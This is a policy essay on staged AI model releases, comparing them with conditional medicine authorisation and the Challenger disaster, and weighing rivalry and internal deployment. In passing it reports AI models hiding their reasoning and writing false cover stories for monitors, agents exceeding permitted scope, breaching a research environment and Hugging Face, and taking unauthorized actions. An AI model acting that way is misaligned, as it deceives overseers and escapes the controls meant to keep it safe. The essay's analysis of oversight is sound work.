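Conversion to a standard authorisation is a poor model for AI safeguards because people keep looking for ways around them. A filter that passes a test in March may be useless in April because somebody has published a jailbreak, so a developer has to keep testing it for as long as people attack it. The EU can sensibly let a proven medicine keep its authorisation indefinitely, because the drug's molecule is the same ten years after its trial and nobody is trying to stop it working.

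Antibiotics are the closest exception, because bacteria become resistant and one patient's careless use can harm strangers. The EU reform therefore makes prescriptions mandatory for all antimicrobials. But people who want to misuse an AI model can also study the developer's safety documentation and plan around it, which bacteria can't do.

AI developers also cannot run the decisive kind of trial for severe misuse. Makena's second trial could compare its groups with 1,708 participants because about one woman in nine gave birth before 35 weeks. If a model helps with one catastrophe in a hundred million sessions, no ethical trial could show whether a new filter prevents it. A developer can still run randomised trials on other questions, for example by giving a new filter to half its accounts and comparing how often honest users get blocked. For misuse it has to rely on paid attackers and seeded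 attempts, which are more like laboratory studies than clinical trials. Success against them is a surrogate endpoint, like tumour shrinkage, and someone has to show that it predicts less harm in real use.

The timescales differ too. EU cancer drugs had a median of almost four years to meet their last obligation, and an AI model would probably be replaced before an obligation that long was due. But AI tests can be much faster than survival trials, and several weeks may be enough for a serious attempt to break the safeguards. A regulator could set deadlines in weeks and attach the duty to the safeguards, since developers often reuse them in the next model. It could also copy the American rule on trials by requiring testers to start attacking the safeguards before release.

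### An FDA for AI?

The largest difference is who decides whether the evidence is good enough. A drug company needs a regulator's approval, while AI developers in the US and the EU generally release models without anyone's approval. Several people have proposed requiring approval for AI too. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for a federal agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until their makers had shown that they were safe and effective. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to the US Senate that an agency license the most capable models. In *Safe before sale*, published the same year by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed that developers of the most advanced models should have to prove safety at approval points during development and release.

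The best argument for such a system is that it produces evidence. Drug companies spend years on trials largely because they can't sell their drugs otherwise. An AI developer that can release a model anyway has less reason to pay for tests that might delay it. An agency that sees every company's results can also learn which tests predict trouble, which no single company can do.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell explain why FDA-style approval is difficult to apply to AI. The product is hard to define, and some harms are so uncertain that nobody can assign them probabilities. Risks can spread from one system to others, and many companies build, adapt and use a model. They think regulators should first learn from milder rules and better tests, though they do not rule out approval.

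Their point about the product is serious, because a drug is a fixed substance with a stated dose and use, whereas a model's danger changes when someone adds tools, removes a filter or retrains it. A regulator might reasonably approve Anthropic's Fable 5.1 for the public but refuse Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. It would therefore have to approve a combination of model, safeguards and users, and review that approval when any of them changed. This is feasible when a few frontier developers host their own models, but much harder once thousands of companies can alter downloaded weights.

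Other critics worry about delay and competition. The EU reform shortens EMA's assessment time from 210 to 180 days, which is still three times as long as Anthropic took between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Large companies can withstand a long review more easily than small ones, so licensing could protect the firms that ask for it. Officials may also become too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a harmful product but rarely notices the benefits of one they delayed. They can also be too lenient when the people who want a product are visible and organised, as may have happened with Translarna.

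Conditional approval would partly answer the complaint about delay, because a developer could begin with a limited use while it finished its tests. The regulator would still have to judge benefit and risk early. The EMA can do this with data from about 100 patients because it knows how the disease progresses without treatment and can see whether tumours shrink. An AI regulator would have no comparable baseline for a catastrophe that has never happened, so it would have to begin with uses whose failures it could observe and limit.

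## Do these options manage doubt or postpone the judgment?

An AI regulator that began with uses whose failures it could observe would eventually have to decide about those whose failures it could not. A developer that first releases a model to vetted users faces the same problem, because that decision may be sound and still not make it easier to decide on wider release.

A partial release manages residual doubt if someone has judged the safeguards adequate for the people who get access, and evidence is coming that could change what happens next. It postpones the judgment if people go on using the model while nobody looks for that evidence, or nobody acts on it.

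### Reasons to think they manage it

Letting fifty security firms use a model is a different decision from letting everyone use it, and usually an easier one. In the earlier example, with the same doubt of 20%, full release was worth −100 and vetted access was worth +5. The developer can admit the firms without knowing whether its filters would stop a criminal, and it may never need to know. If Anthropic permanently limited Mythos to vetted users and offered everyone else Fable, it would have decided against public access to Mythos rather than postponed the decision.

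Releasing one version and restricting the other only works if the public can't turn the first into the second. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk for public release, so an easy way around Fable 5's safeguards would create much the same risk. The developer therefore still has to judge the safeguards on the version it releases.

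Some evidence also appears only when people use a model. Use by some employees revealed misbehavior in OpenAI's long-running model that the company's earlier tests had missed.

The time between stages can reduce the risk as well as reveal it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and test a model, and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Anthropic has put some effort into reducing the risk, moving around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet exit criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), which also reported the move.

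In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei claims careful work will make AI safe but doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out if this were false. The objection is strongest for future models that might deceive their developers. For ordinary misuse, there is decent evidence that work on safeguards helps, such as the rise in refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

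Defenders gain time too, though perhaps not much. *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that within months of OpenAI's first releases to trusted defenders in 2026, other companies published open-weight models whose cyber capabilities OpenAI considered only a few months behind the frontier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported that an AI agent took about 15 minutes to find 13 security problems on his own website and another hour to deal with them. If repair takes four times as long as discovery on a small site with one owner, a few months is not long for a hospital network that has to test every change. But even a short head start has some value, whether or not anyone learns more about the safeguards in the meantime.

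### The next decision may get no new evidence

The good conduct of vetted users is weak evidence of how the public would behave. A developer can pay skilled attackers to provide better evidence, but the attackers could do most of this work without a release. The developer therefore has to justify vetted access by its benefit to the vetted users, and shouldn't describe it as a test.

Even well-designed stages may become less informative. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports insiders' claims that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In the earlier example, a first stage open to ordinary users was worth running only if the developer had at least a 58.5% chance of detecting inadequate safeguards. If models get better at hiding things and the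 developer keeps the same procedure, its chance of detection could fall below that figure without the developer noticing.

Developers can partly make up for this by monitoring actions as well as written reasoning. According to People Matters, OpenAI has proposed that the first capability threshold shared by all developers should prioritise monitorability. This is the right priority because every later decision depends on whether the monitors work.

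### The pull towards wider access

Glasswing, Daybreak, Fairwind and the GPT-Rosalind programme all grew in 2026. Better safeguards would also justify that growth, so it doesn't prove that the developers postponed judgment. It is still a concern because once customers depend on a model, a developer may need much stronger evidence to withdraw it than to refuse its release.

Some of this reluctance is reasonable. In the earlier example, full release breaks even at a doubt of 10%. Now suppose customers have built systems on the model, and losing it suddenly would do 50 of damage. If the benefit and harm still lie ahead, then:

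value of keeping the model available = 100 − 1,000 × doubt

value of withdrawing it = −50

These are equal at a doubt of 15%. A developer with a doubt of 12% should therefore not release a model, but should not withdraw one it has already released. It might be right both to release a model at 8% and to keep it available after a new jailbreak raises the doubt to 12%. The public would then have a model that the developer would not have released if it had known about the jailbreak. Preparing for withdrawal makes this less likely. If a fallback model cut the damage from 50 to 10, withdrawal would become the better choice at 11%.

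Research on medicines suggests that regulators also leave some products on the market after bad results. Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021) examined cancer drugs with accelerated approval in the US whose confirmatory trials had failed to meet their main goal. Of 18 such approved uses, manufacturers had withdrawn 11, the FDA had revoked one, and six were still on the label. A failed trial doesn't prove that a drug is useless, so some of the six may have deserved to stay. But the FDA had revoked only one approval itself, which suggests it relied heavily on companies to give up the rest.

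Part of the explanation may be psychological. In experiments by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), people who had just received a mug typically wanted about twice as much to sell it as other people would pay for one. Losing a medicine, or a model that a business runs on, matters far more. The people who would lose it also know who they are and can complain, while the people a withdrawal would protect usually can't be identified.

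AI developers also have revenue at stake. The Next Web reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026, called for a coordinated slowdown among AI labs on 5 June, and released Fable 5 on 9 June. This sequence shows how strong the competing pressures were, though it doesn't establish that the listing hurried the release.

The best evidence against the pull is that developers have held back models when doing so was expensive. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic announced on 30 November, 11 days after its shares started trading, that it was delaying the initial training of its next model from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors don't always punish caution, though they may have been reacting to something else. Because the public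 had never used either model, these decisions are good evidence that a developer can decline to start a release, but not that it would withdraw a popular product.

### When a missed condition becomes normal

A condition can also lose its force without anyone deciding to drop it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers found such damage after the second flight, in 1981, and again after several later ones. They analysed it, judged it to be within a safe margin and let the flights continue. Each decision made the next one easier, because the engineers had come to expect damage that at first surprised them.

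Vaughan found that most of the people involved were following their organisation's rules. The night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged their evidence, the engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, and the company's managers reversed the advice. By then the engineers effectively had to show that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe.

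The shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before the Challenger disaster. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight, so it was poor evidence that the seals were good enough. An AI developer whose agents regularly exceed their permitted scope without doing serious damage could likewise mistake that record for good evidence that its safeguards are adequate.

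Some developers have relaxed their rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training at a set capability threshold unless it could be certain of safety, and replaced it with more flexible responses. According to Semafor, an executive explained the change partly by saying that one company's commitment made little sense if its competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first.

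Anthropic could reply that it has not treated its own incidents as normal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. That is the opposite of what Vaughan described, although Anthropic didn't slow its development broadly at the time. The November delay is better still because it has a safe default, which is that training stays on hold if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Its weakness is that Anthropic itself judges whether the progress is satisfactory.

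Amodei now wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits. Mowshowitz supports these but worries that developers could comply on paper while changing little. The EU's experience with medicines suggests that he is right to worry, since some stayed on sale for years without the promised evidence, despite a binding obligation with a public deadline.

### Rivals and the real deadline

A competitor's release can end a delay before the evidence arrives. In the earlier example, some attackers who couldn't get the developer's model would use another company's instead. If they would do a share r of the harm anyway, then:

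doubt at which full release breaks even = 10% / (1 − r)

The threshold of doubt for full release is 10% if there are no substitutes, 20% if r is one half and 40% if r is three quarters. A developer whose doubt stays at 20% should wait at first, but it could justify full release once r passed one half, even if it had learned nothing about its safeguards. It would have postponed the judgment until its decision made much less difference.

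The deadline may be close. WPXI reports Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a three-month delay would have then.

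Common limits are the best answer to this problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers commit not to cross agreed capability limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). If every developer kept to the limits, r would stay low while they waited.

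An agreement to pause would be hard to reach. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause, and that Chinese companies had produced competitive models. Developers also disagree about when a pause is necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was pausing work over Astra, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report.

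Without an agreement, a developer can still accept some delay. OpenAI paused in September despite the competitive disadvantage it acknowledged. A six-week delay uses up a substantial part of a lead of a few months, but not all of it. Rivalry is therefore a better argument against waiting a year for perfect evidence than against spending a few more weeks attacking the safeguards.

### Models that stay inside the company

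Even strict limits on customers' access do not stop a developer from running a dangerous model itself. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. By August, Anthropic also had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. Withholding such a model greatly reduces the risk that outsiders will misuse it, but the model could still act against its developer's intentions or help build a successor that does.

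This concern became much more public on 24 November 2026, when Mills reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described these models as difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Insiders also debated whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and give customers only products based on them. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

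OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. It also said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and cited the delay to its next model. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the original report did not name any of the employees or include a response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

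The report is good evidence of serious disagreement within both companies. It is weaker evidence about the models, because outsiders can't check the tests the sources described and don't know how many employees share the sources' view. But there were earlier signs of concern. In September, some AI workers were urging executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards, according to The Irish Times. Korbak, Wang and Balesni recall in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

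OpenAI had dismissed these three safety researchers in October. The researchers wrote to the company's safety bodies that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI defended its decision and alleged a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Whichever side is right, the dismissals could help explain why Mills' sources stayed anonymous. They also matter for release decisions, because employees often see worrying results first, and a developer can't act on those results if employees are afraid to report them.

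Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the industry, objects in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* that chief executives with large financial interests decide what to release. He wants independent scientific panels to review models as the FDA reviews drugs. This would remove a conflict of interest. But a panel that met only before public release would review a model too late if it was already working on the company's own code.

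The developers' best reply is that they can stage internal use too. OpenAI reviews safety before internal deployment, and Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Two weeks is longer than OpenAI took to learn of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so testers might discover a similar incident during the wait, though its value depends on what they do in that time.

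### Three questions to ask about a partial release

These arguments suggest a test that outsiders can apply to any partial release:

1. Was adequacy judged for the group that received access?
2. Could the evidence owed have changed the next decision?
3. What happened when it fell due?

If the answer to the first question is no, even the small release was a gamble. If the answer to the second is no, the release may still be worthwhile for its users, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to widen access. The answer to the third shows whether anyone acted on the evidence. In the table, "not published" means that the developer or government does not appear to have published the answer.

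| Case | Judged for this group? | Could the evidence change the next decision? | What happened when it fell due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Yes: Anthropic chose about 50 organisations and excluded the public | Yes, since wider release depended on new safeguards; pass mark not published | Due date not published; Fable 5 followed after two months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes: OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and limited the advanced cyber functions further | Partly: yes before launch, hardly during the first days of access | General release went ahead; result for the advanced cyber functions not published |
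| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | Officials approved about 20 customers; criteria not published | Not published | No binding date; wider release followed, but test results not published |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Apparently: Google treated cyber defenders and the public separately | Yes for the attack teams' results, hardly for the defenders' experience; pass mark not published | Due date not published; access widened after 13 days |
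| DeepSeek's framework | Yes on paper, with separate decisions on hosting and downloads | Yes on paper; required safety margin not published | Too early to tell |
| EU medicines | Yes, for stated groups of patients | Yes: a failed trial can end the authorisation | Mixed: many deadlines missed or extended, few medicines removed |

It is hard to say whether OpenAI postponed the judgment on GPT-6 Astra, because it made several decisions. Bad results from the smaller runs in August could presumably have kept its largest training run on hold, since OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests. But the first organisations to get Astra had it for only days before paying customers were due to get it, so that stage was closer to a small launch than to a test.

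The answer is "partly" instead of "no" because of the advanced cyber functions. OpenAI was managing its doubt well if it withheld them from Daybreak Blue customers because of bad test results. But it may have only changed its product plans, in which case the delay is not evidence about the safeguards. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing its reason for the delay.

For EU medicines, the third answer depends on whether the regulator already has the evidence. For Translarna's first two years on the market, the committee had no new result to act on, so waiting was reasonable. The committee then received the result but asked for another trial anyway, and for the next eight years the authorisation mostly postponed the judgment.

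For EU medicines as a whole, the time between a failed trial and the final decision would be a more useful measure than the number of withdrawals, which can't settle the question. That time was less than a year for Lartruvo and more than eight years for Translarna.
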